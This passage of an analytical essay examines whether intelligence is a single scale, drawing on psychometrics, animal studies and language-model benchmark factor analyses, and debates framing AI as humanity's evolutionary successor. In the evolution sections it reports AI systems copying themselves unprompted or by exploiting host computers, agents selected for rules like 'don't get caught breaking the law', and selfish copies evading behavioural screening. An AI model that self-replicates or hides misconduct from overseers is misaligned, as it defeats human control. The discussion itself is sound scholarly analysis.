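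The most direct explanation is that every test draws on one underlying ability, such as mental speed or the efficiency of a particular brain network. The correlations can't establish this, because many overlapping abilities would produce them too, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. For example, fifteen unrelated abilities could fall into three groups of five. If test 1 uses groups A and B, test 2 uses A and C, and test 3 uses B and C, each test uses ten abilities and shares five with each of the others. Each pair of tests then has a correlation of 0.5, and the first component again explains 67% of the variance, even though no ability is used in all three tests. In process overlap theory, a related modern idea, different tests use some of the same mental processes, such as control of attention.

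According to a third account, mutualism, abilities that start out separate reinforce one another as a child develops. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, or mistaking a mathematical abstraction for a real thing in the head. The fifteen abilities show that the charge is fair against anyone who infers a single ability from positive correlations alone. But *g* can still be useful. A price index isn't a thing in the shops either, but people can use it to work out whether their wages will go as far as last year. Krakauer makes the same distinction between "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, and "psychological *g*", a cause that would explain it.

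All three accounts allow a rough ranking of people, so the evidence from human tests favours the idea of a single scale, at least within our species. The accounts differ in what they imply for other minds. If the correlations come from the way children develop, or from processes that human brains happen to reuse, there is little reason to expect them in a machine built differently.

### General intelligence in animals

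Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, found studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted researchers to validate the factor before calling it general intelligence. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a *g* factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, and puts its typical share of the variation at around 40%, not far below the human figure. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, reported a *g* factor in pigeons.

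A meta-analysis makes the case look weaker. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, two abilities share only about 3% of their variance. For comparison, if the first component of ten human tests explained half the variance, the tests would have an average correlation of about 0.44.

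The 40% and the 0.185 can both be right. By the formula above, four tests with correlations of 0.185 have a first component that explains 39% of the variance. Four unrelated tests would already reach 25%, so much of the 40% is not evidence that abilities rise together. Poirier and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can mislead when researchers misapply it. Still, the correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species.

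Critics of Burkart and colleagues also doubted that a shared ability can be inferred from correlations. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Some animal researchers are similarly careful about their own results. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the common factor found in dogs as "presently only a statistical construct".

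Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, had a further concern about ranking species by cognitive ability, and it is the one that matters most for superintelligence. A strong *g* factor in mice would show that a mouse good at one task tends to be good at others. It would not show that mice rank below monkeys, let alone how far a machine could surpass people. The animal studies therefore weakly support general ability within a species and provide very little evidence about how species rank against each other.

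### One factor or several in language models?

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) as the tests. Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it "achievement", because the scores resembled acquired knowledge more than skill at new kinds of problem. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compressed benchmark scores into a few components and used these to predict how models would do on other tasks.

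The most ambitious attempt at a single scale came in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on the same line, using 1,324 scores (about a fifth of the possible combinations). They assumed that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-5 came out with a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 with 1.60, so the formula predicts 93% and 83% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with the same α and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 50% and 26%.

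A single score per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, although most of those results had been used to fit the formula. A better test used an outside measure, the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. The single score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that the score captures something broader than skill at particular tests.

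Ho and colleagues nevertheless say that one number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI, the research group where most of the team worked, examined what a single number misses in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second, borderline significant component combines strength at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, with weakness at vision and maths. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it.

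Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares the index to an IQ test but warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own domain. Epoch also publishes separate scores for some domains. A model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155, for example, does better on maths than on the rest. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method forces every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these scores cannot show whether abilities improve at the same rate. The general index also contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to bring in 34 to build a cyber score, so anyone who used the general index to judge cyber danger was assuming that cyber ability rises with other abilities.

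The distances on such a scale are also open to question. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on Epoch's index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. Ho and colleagues also admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the models' answers are the same.

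*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and again found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper attributes this partly to the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival method of testing AI, make a similar complaint. They add that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that nearly all current models have or nearly all lack, because the models hardly differ in it.

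### Do larger models simply get more of everything?

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with spelling ability because both increase with age. Correlations between AI models' abilities might arise the same way, since newer and larger models generally receive more data and computing power. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but cautions that models released years apart, such as GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, will rank in the same order on almost any test.

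Two studies tried to remove this effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared models on 19 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Adjusting for the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model) lowered the average to 0.48 and made a few pairs of tasks slightly negatively correlated. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but a moderate correlation remains.

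Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected size. In a conventional analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's own model, which adjusts for size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, had two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36%. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no adjustment for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So the S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adjusting for size added little.

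Krakauer adjusted for release date. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that scored better than expected for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too. That favours a common factor, though 19 models is a small sample. The adjustment also removes only part of the confound, since one company may have spent more on data and computing than its rivals did in the same month. Neither study controlled directly for both data and computing.

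Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among the next seven and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to support a trend. Correlations also tend to shrink when test-takers are close in ability, whatever the cause.

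Removing the first component produces negative correlations almost automatically, which makes a second piece of evidence for specialisation weaker than it looks. When Krakauer removed that component, the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. In the table of eight people, every pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5 after the removal, although nothing in the table involves a trade-off. For five equally correlated tests, the figure is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The exceptions are more informative. Difficult maths and science benchmarks still went together, and so did simple arithmetic and coding.

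Data and computing power can be a confound even if they are a genuine common cause that raises every ability, because it matters how they raise them. Epoch's article on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

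Epoch took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. One of Anthropic's models has since settled the invariant subspace problem, but this improvement fits either world. It could have come from better general ability or, as in the contingent world, from extra work on maths.

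Forecasters may find it hard to tell the two worlds apart as long as developers keep paying. The distinction matters more for Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. In a deep world, an AI that made itself better at AI research would probably also become better at politics and biology, while in a contingent world it would have to work on those separately. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual for it.

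### A strong common factor and an uneven profile

Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities, though the ADeLe Team thinks these two claims are inconsistent. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a maths test where the average person scores 50. On a clock-reading test where the average person scores 90, the same models score 20, 30 and 40. The correlation between the tests is 1, and a single component explains all of the variance, yet every model is better than the average person at maths and worse at reading clocks. Correlations don't depend on the models' average score on each test, but those averages make the models' profile look uneven beside a human one.

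Real AI models have shown this unevenness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that a Gemini model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Robots completed only 12% of real household tasks.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this unevenness. They express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below a human average, then calculate how widely those numbers spread. The result, called jaggedness, is 0 for a system that is equally far above people at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the average for human experts on a maths competition but 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles,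 which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, both above average, so its jaggedness was lower, at 0.91.

The newer model beats the human average at both tasks and dominates its predecessor. That supports the view that the gaps will fill in as models improve. But two tasks are little evidence, and the measure is biased. Morris and colleagues cap each score at a limit, such as three standard deviations, to stop extreme results from outweighing the rest. Once a model reaches the cap in maths, further progress there doesn't count, and any improvement in its weaker areas will make it look smoother.

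The older model did better than the human average at one task and worse at the other, which also shows why an index that ranks AI systems well may not work for comparing people with them.

Rapid progress in a single field does not by itself show whether abilities rise together. Stanford HAI records that AI's score at the mathematical Olympiad rose from a silver-medal 28 points in 2024 to a gold-medal 35 in 2025. By late 2026, AI was settling open research problems. Either an enormous increase in general ability or heavy investment in mathematics could have produced these results.

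## Is advanced AI the next stage of evolution?

Medieval scholars, building on Aristotle, arranged nature as a ladder, with plants below animals and animals below humans. The theory of evolution encouraged people to read this ladder as a history that could have a next stage. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler proposed that machines would be that stage. His article "Darwin among the Machines" predicted that they would "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. Boudry and Friederich quote Butler in *The Selfish Machine?* and link many such predictions to an outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards ever greater perfection.

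The idea has since had distinguished supporters. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, suggested in 2023 that humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has argued in talks that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it. Some biologists also take the prospect seriously. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Eörs Szathmáry warned of a new "major transition" in which AI will "replace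 or at least dominate humans".

This successor framing combines three independent claims, which are descent (AI inherits from humans), selection (AI populations evolve by Darwinian means) and progress (evolution moves towards greater intelligence). For example, children descend from their parents without being an advance on them, and rats that reach an island can wipe out birds they aren't descended from.

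### What do models inherit from people?

People pass things on to a language model mainly through text. The model's parameters start as random numbers, and a program adjusts them over an enormous body of writing so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. They also choose its design and the tests it has to pass.

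*Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, presents language models as descendants of human thought, calling them "abstractions of human cognition implemented in a different substrate". That probably goes too far, because training text records what people's thinking produced. A model may learn to produce similar text by other means, just as a pocket calculator gets the same totals as a bookkeeper by a different process.

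Still, a great deal passes from people to models, mostly things people learned rather than inherited genetically. Genes don't transmit what parents have learned, so the child of two French speakers has to learn French. Training text transmits French, calculus and the plots of novels, but it conveys hunger and fear only as things people have written about. Models can also pick up human vices from this text. Boudry suggests in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that models produce deceptive text in some situations because people do, and the models learned from people's writing.

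Genetic inheritance is also far more exact than a language model's inheritance from humans. According to Boudry and Friederich, cells with a nucleus generally make at most one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, and an animal has one or two parents. A language model has millions of human contributors and contains no copy of any part of them. Inheritance from one model to the next can be more exact than in biology, because a computer can copy the parameters perfectly. It can also include what the earlier model learned, as in Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

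The claim of descent is therefore true of culture and false of genes. It is also a weak claim, because encyclopedias descend from people in the same way and nobody calls them the next stage of evolution. The human share may shrink, too, if AI systems produce more of the training data for later ones, as Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects they could. (Whether descent would make it good for AI to replace people is a separate, moral question.)

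### Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. None of them mentions DNA, so they can apply to the model versions that companies copy, modify and retire:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies offer large and small models, and customers adapt them to different jobs.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents. A new version often starts from the parameters of an old one. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
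- **Differential reproduction:** some variants leave more offspring than others. Companies run more copies of a popular model and base new versions on it, and rivals imitate it. They retire models that few people use.

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, concludes that AI meets all three. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is less sure, and says that today's language models broadly fit a pattern of "persistence without descent", in which a system stays in place while its owners keep retraining it. Much depends on what counts as an individual. ChatGPT as a service has persisted and changed, its successive versions look like parents and offspring, and the running copies of any one version are identical. Models may not even need to reproduce to evolve. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations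 to argue that populations can evolve by natural selection when their members don't reproduce.

Hendrycks mainly worries about which AI agents selection would favour. He expects companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI agents, because those that hold back will lose to rivals. Some will give their agents weaker rules, such as "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". An agent with weaker rules has more options, so it will usually do better, and people will copy it more. Over many generations, which could be very short, the most influential agents would become selfish, by which Hendrycks means that they spread their own information at the expense of others. They need not intend this, just as lions that kill the cubs of rival males don't intend to spread their genes.

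As an invented example, suppose companies run 100 copies of an agent, 50 following the strict rule and 50 the loose one. Each strict copy leads to one copy in the next round, and each loose copy leads to 1.2 because it earns its owner more. After one round there are 50 strict copies and 60 loose ones, so the loose share rises from 50% to 54.5%. After ten rounds it is 86%.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal justification for Lewontin's conditions, divides such a change into two parts:

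Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is the trait (0 for a strict copy and 1 for a loose one), *w* is the number of copies that each copy leaves, Δz is the average difference between a copy and its descendants, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection, which in the example is 0.05/1.1, or 4.5 percentage points. The second term is the effect of changes between a copy and its descendants, which has been zero so far.

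Developers can change the second term by finding loose copies and retraining them to be strict. If they retrain half of the new loose copies, the second term is −27.3 points, and the loose share falls from 50% to 27.3% in one round. If they retrain only one in ten each round, the loose share settles at 40%. They have to retrain at least one in six each round to eliminate the loose version.

### Domestication and its limits

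In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so meek dogs leave more offspring. Selection operates here as much as it does among lions, but it favours the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but argue that the difference determines which traits it favours.

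One test for domestication is whether people control reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated. Developers built GPT-5 and decided to release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Butler imagined that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, but so far the machines are the domesticated ones.

Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit only from their parents, and variations are small and unplanned. AI development is further from these cases because companies borrow from one another, make large changes at once and have some idea of what those changes will do.

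Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the analogy doesn't show that AI is safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select for lethal AI systems. Hendrycks's point about competition is also partly right, because companies can collectively breed something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear energy became safer over the decades even though firms and states competed. Airline passengers wanted to survive, and security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But air passengers bear the risk of the flights they buy, whereas someone who buys a loosely controlled AI agent may profit from it while strangers bear the harm. Customers therefore can't be relied on to select for safety, and regulators would have to do it instead.

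*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what counts as fit and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. The three think even breeding could go wrong, because developers choose AI systems for cognitive ability, which might make the systems harder to control. Farmers don't face this problem when they choose animals for their fur or milk. Boudry replies that people have bred chess computers for decades, and that these now beat every grandmaster but haven't become harder to control. The example shows that ability doesn't always bring a wish to dominate, but it is weak evidence about systems that, unlike a chess program, can write software and influence people.

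*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a better point about what breeders can see. It notes that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. In the example above, developers can retrain only the loose copies they catch, so if some are harder to detect than others, those will survive. Boudry and Friederich object that a model which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. This objection works against stories about deliberate scheming. But Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intention, and imperfect screening could have the same effect on AI.

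The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close AI is to reproducing without human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They grant that these abilities did not evolve. Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually "go feral", as escaped farm animals do, but compares them to computer viruses, which have never permanently outpaced the defences against them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is hard to apply in governance until someone can measure it.

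Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, claims that only evolved systems have a lasting drive to persist. He argues that a designed superintelligence would rewrite its own goal. His example is a program that earns 100 points for putting sliding tiles in order, minus one point per move, so its best possible score is 98, in two moves. If it can replace the scoring rule with one that always gives an infinite score, it has no reason to move a tile again. But if the program judged this change by its existing rule, the change would earn it nothing, since the tiles would still be out of order. Designed systems may therefore keep their goals. The theory of evolution can't settle whether they would also try to preserve themselves, because that is a question about goals in general.

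On the present evidence, people do most of the selecting among AI versions. Selection without human control would not necessarily produce greater intelligence. In Tierra, a digital world where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, short parasitic programs evolved that used their neighbours' copying instructions. They spread partly because they were so small.

### Why biologists prefer a tree to a ladder

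Biologists draw the history of life as a branching tree rather than a ladder with a top rung. Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived several million years ago, and chimpanzees have been evolving ever since, so they aren't our ancestors. Today's bacteria aren't an early stage either, since their ancestry goes back as far as ours. All living species are tips of the tree, and it makes no sense to ask which of them comes next after the others.

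Evolution also does not generally favor complexity. Cave fish have lost their eyes and tapeworms their guts, because in their surroundings these organs were a net disadvantage. Brains have the disadvantage of needing a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, according to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026). Relative brain size has grown in some lines of mammals over the past 60 million years, but many successful groups show no such trend. Insects have fewer than a million neurons each, yet there are roughly 200 times as many insect species as mammal species.

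### Has general intelligence proved its value?

In an August 2026 paper, Klotz goes further and asks whether general intelligence is a good way for a species to survive at all. People usually judge a species' success by its technology or its control over the environment, which intelligent species are good at. Klotz prefers to judge it by how long a lineage lasts, because that standard applies to bacteria and humans alike.

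Judged by how long they have lasted, humans rank far below several lineages that have nothing like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Crocodilians go back about 250 million years, sharks more than 400 million, horseshoe crabs more than 450 million and nautiloids about 500 million. Cyanobacteria, which put the oxygen into the atmosphere, have existed for around three billion years.

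These figures compare one species with whole lineages, which inflates the contrast. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and a typical animal species lasts only a few million. Mammals, the lineage that includes humans, are over 200 million years old. Klotz does acknowledge another bias, that nobody can count all the simple lineages that died out. The ages of other groups support the conclusion that long survival doesn't require intelligence, but they can't settle whether intelligence shortens survival.

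Klotz has some direct evidence on that question. Sol and colleagues found in 2007 that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, but Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found in 2016 that larger-brained mammals run a greater risk of extinction. These mammals have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. A large brain may help an individual survive but endanger its species. Most threats to mammals today come from people, though, so the 2016 finding may partly show how badly large-brained animals cope with an even larger-brained species.

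Mass extinctions offer a different test. The one that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago eliminated about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to live in burrows or water. Mammals survived it with modest brains, which grew larger only later, as mammals moved into the places the dinosaurs had left. In the extinction of 252 million years ago, which eliminated about 81% of marine species, small and unspecialised animals again did best. Across such events, the most consistent advantage was a wide geographic range. But no animal alive at either time had general intelligence, so the fossil record can only be used to compare somewhat bigger brains with somewhat smaller ones, not to judge how a species with anything like a space programme would fare. Klotz concedes that a sufficiently advanced species might deflect an asteroid, but calls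 this speculative.

The paper's most original argument is what Klotz calls the "existential risk paradox". He argues that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that endangers the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, and they can now also engineer pandemics. Klotz thinks the danger is inherent in general intelligence, because understanding the world well enough to change it also means being able to wreck it. AI with general intelligence would have the same problem even if its goals matched ours.

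Humans are probably not the only organisms to have endangered life on a large scale. The oxygen that cyanobacteria released was poisonous to much of the life around them, and some geologists think it set off an ice age that covered most of the planet. Humans, unusually, can see such a danger coming. Klotz regards this as the best objection to his argument, and replies that people have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. He may be right, but his evidence comes from only one species, which has not gone extinct.

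Klotz claims to have shown only that the long-term value of intelligence is unproven, not that intelligence is harmful. This is convincing, and it counts against treating human success as proof that evolution rewards intelligence. But it doesn't make a takeover by AI less likely. Humans have transformed the planet in far less time than horseshoe crabs have existed, and AI could displace people without lasting long itself. Klotz's use of persistence as the standard is also a choice, like the choice of domains in a test of intelligence. Bacteria do best by that standard, but humans would rank above them if the standard were how quickly a species has changed its surroundings.

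### A rising maximum without a direction

Defenders of evolutionary progress can give up the idea that species form a ladder from lower to higher and still point out that the most complex or intelligent organism alive is now far beyond the very simple organisms with which life began. Stephen Jay Gould argued that such a rise needs no built-in direction, because life started close to the lowest possible complexity and could spread only towards greater complexity.

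In a toy model of evolution, one lineage starts at level 1, the simplest level at which anything can live. In each round, every lineage splits into two branches. One moves up a level and the other moves down, except at level 1, where the lower branch stays put. After ten rounds there are 1,024 lineages. The most common level is still the first, with 252 lineages, but one lineage has reached level 11. The highest level has risen in every round, even though any lineage above level 1 was as likely to move down as up.

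This is a good reply to critics who think that rejecting the evolutionary ladder refutes the successor framing. Evolution could have produced humans without any tendency towards intelligence, and something could still surpass them. But the model supports a much weaker claim than "next stage" implies. It assumes a single scale of levels, which is doubtful for minds. In the model, half of the branches from the leading lineage fall back, and if that lineage dies out, the record falls too. The model also doesn't predict when the record will next rise or by how much.

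The recent rise in AI ability also has a different cause, which is that developers are trying to make their systems more capable and spending heavily to do it. AI therefore has a direction, but it comes from people's aims, and people could change it. Calling AI the next stage of evolution obscures this by presenting their decisions as a law of nature.

### Are humans and AI merging?

Some biologists think humans and AI might combine, whereas the ideas of descent and replacement both treat them as separate. These biologists draw on the theory of major transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in 1995. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that the theory was an attempt to describe how complexity has built up in certain lineages. In a typical transition, organisms that used to reproduce independently become parts of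 a larger whole and can then reproduce only within it. The complex cell, for example, probably began when two kinds of microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined together.

In a 2025 opinion piece, Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey suggested that deepening dependence might combine humans and AI into a single evolutionary individual, so that selection would act on the pair as a unit. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, has a related view that merging is a main source of life's complexity, and that human society with its machines is the latest case.

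According to Rainey's 2026 paper, people who depend on a machine become part of a new organism only if the combination itself varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. Rainey considers three routes. AI systems might stay in place and change the conditions under which people live and have children, without reproducing themselves. They might become independent lineages that form partnerships with people, as microbes have done with animals. Or parents might pass AI systems on to their children, along with what the systems learned from the parents.

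Current AI fits the first route, which by itself doesn't create a new individual. The third comes closest, and Rainey points out that parents already hand down devices and accounts. But a human generation takes 25 years or more, while companies replace their models every few months, so whatever a child inherited would differ from the parents' system in almost everything except the stored data. Businesses may be a more likely case. A firm that kept its routines and knowledge in an AI system could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. Such firms would have offspring, and competition could select among them.

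A merger of humans and AI might not produce a mind at all, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual but would still need further organisation to count as a cognitive individual.

Combining with AI would not guarantee people a good position. When an archaeon and a bacterium combined, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. AI could also break away from humans altogether, as tumour cells have in Tasmanian devils. Those cells began in one animal but now spread to others and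 evolve as a separate lineage, harming the devils.

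## Does the concept picture AI as a person?

Critics often object that the concept treats a superintelligence as a very clever human, with human ambition and a wish to rule. Yet Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to spread the concept, have warned against this picture for years. Yudkowsky (2006) thought the greatest danger of AI was that people decide too soon that they understand it. Imagining AI as a person is the easiest way to feel that one understands it.

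### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky asks people to imagine a map on which every point is a possible design for a mind. All humans who have ever lived fit inside one tiny dot on the map, because they share the same brain structures. The idea of such a space predates Yudkowsky's use of it, as the philosopher Aaron Sloman published a paper on its structure in 1984, which Yampolskiy (2014) notes in *The Universe of Minds*.

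*Mind design space is wide*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, criticizes the tendency to imagine AIs as a "weird tribe that lives across the river" and ask what customs the tribe has. "AI" covers all possible minds except human ones, so many questions about how AIs will behave have no answer until someone specifies the design. Claims about all possible AIs are also much riskier than claims about at least one. Even 20 yes-or-no design choices would allow 1,048,576 possible designs, and a single exception would refute a claim about all of them. This counts against both the claim that AI must turn on people and the claim that it must become wise and kind.

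The map doesn't show where real systems will fall, though. Developers don't pick designs at random, and language models learn from human writing, so their behaviour may be closer to ours than the size of the space suggests.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky also complains that people picture intelligence on a parochial scale, a line from a village idiot to Einstein. People deal socially only with other people, so the differences between them look enormous. On the line he prefers, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all stand close together near the left end, and the line continues far to the right.

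The drawing is an attack on anthropocentrism, but it still places intelligence on a line, only a longer one. It also depends on distances along that line, and nobody has a unit for measuring them. Time is a rough substitute. On many tests, AI took several years to cross the human range, which is longer than the drawing might suggest but a small part of the roughly seventy years since AI research began.

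Yudkowsky also had misgivings about the word "superintelligence". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what goal to give a powerful AI, begins with a "misleading terminology alert". In it, he wrote that he would keep using the word but that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate, with "Friendly" meaning safe and good for people. An optimization process is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others, and it needs no feelings or sense of self. In one of his examples, an AI that learns to make humans smile ends up with a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, which would require no malice or lust for power.

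The wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, has an entry called *Really Powerful Optimization Process*. An earlier version said that an AI without human traits or sentience "isn't a successor-species to humanity, or a God to rule us all", but simply a very powerful device. The current version, by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor, greenrd and others, omits the references to a successor species and a God, and says only that such an AI "could theoretically" still be a powerful device. The weaker wording is better because the earlier sentence applied only to AIs that lack human traits and sentience, and left open whether developers would build that kind.

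### Can intelligence go with any goal?

In 2012 Bostrom turned the point about human motives into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. People care about loyalty, free-riders and their reputations because they belong to a social species. An artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things", Bostrom wrote in a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It might care only about counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

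Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use this thesis. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction) as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

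Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. Because of this shift in meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow.

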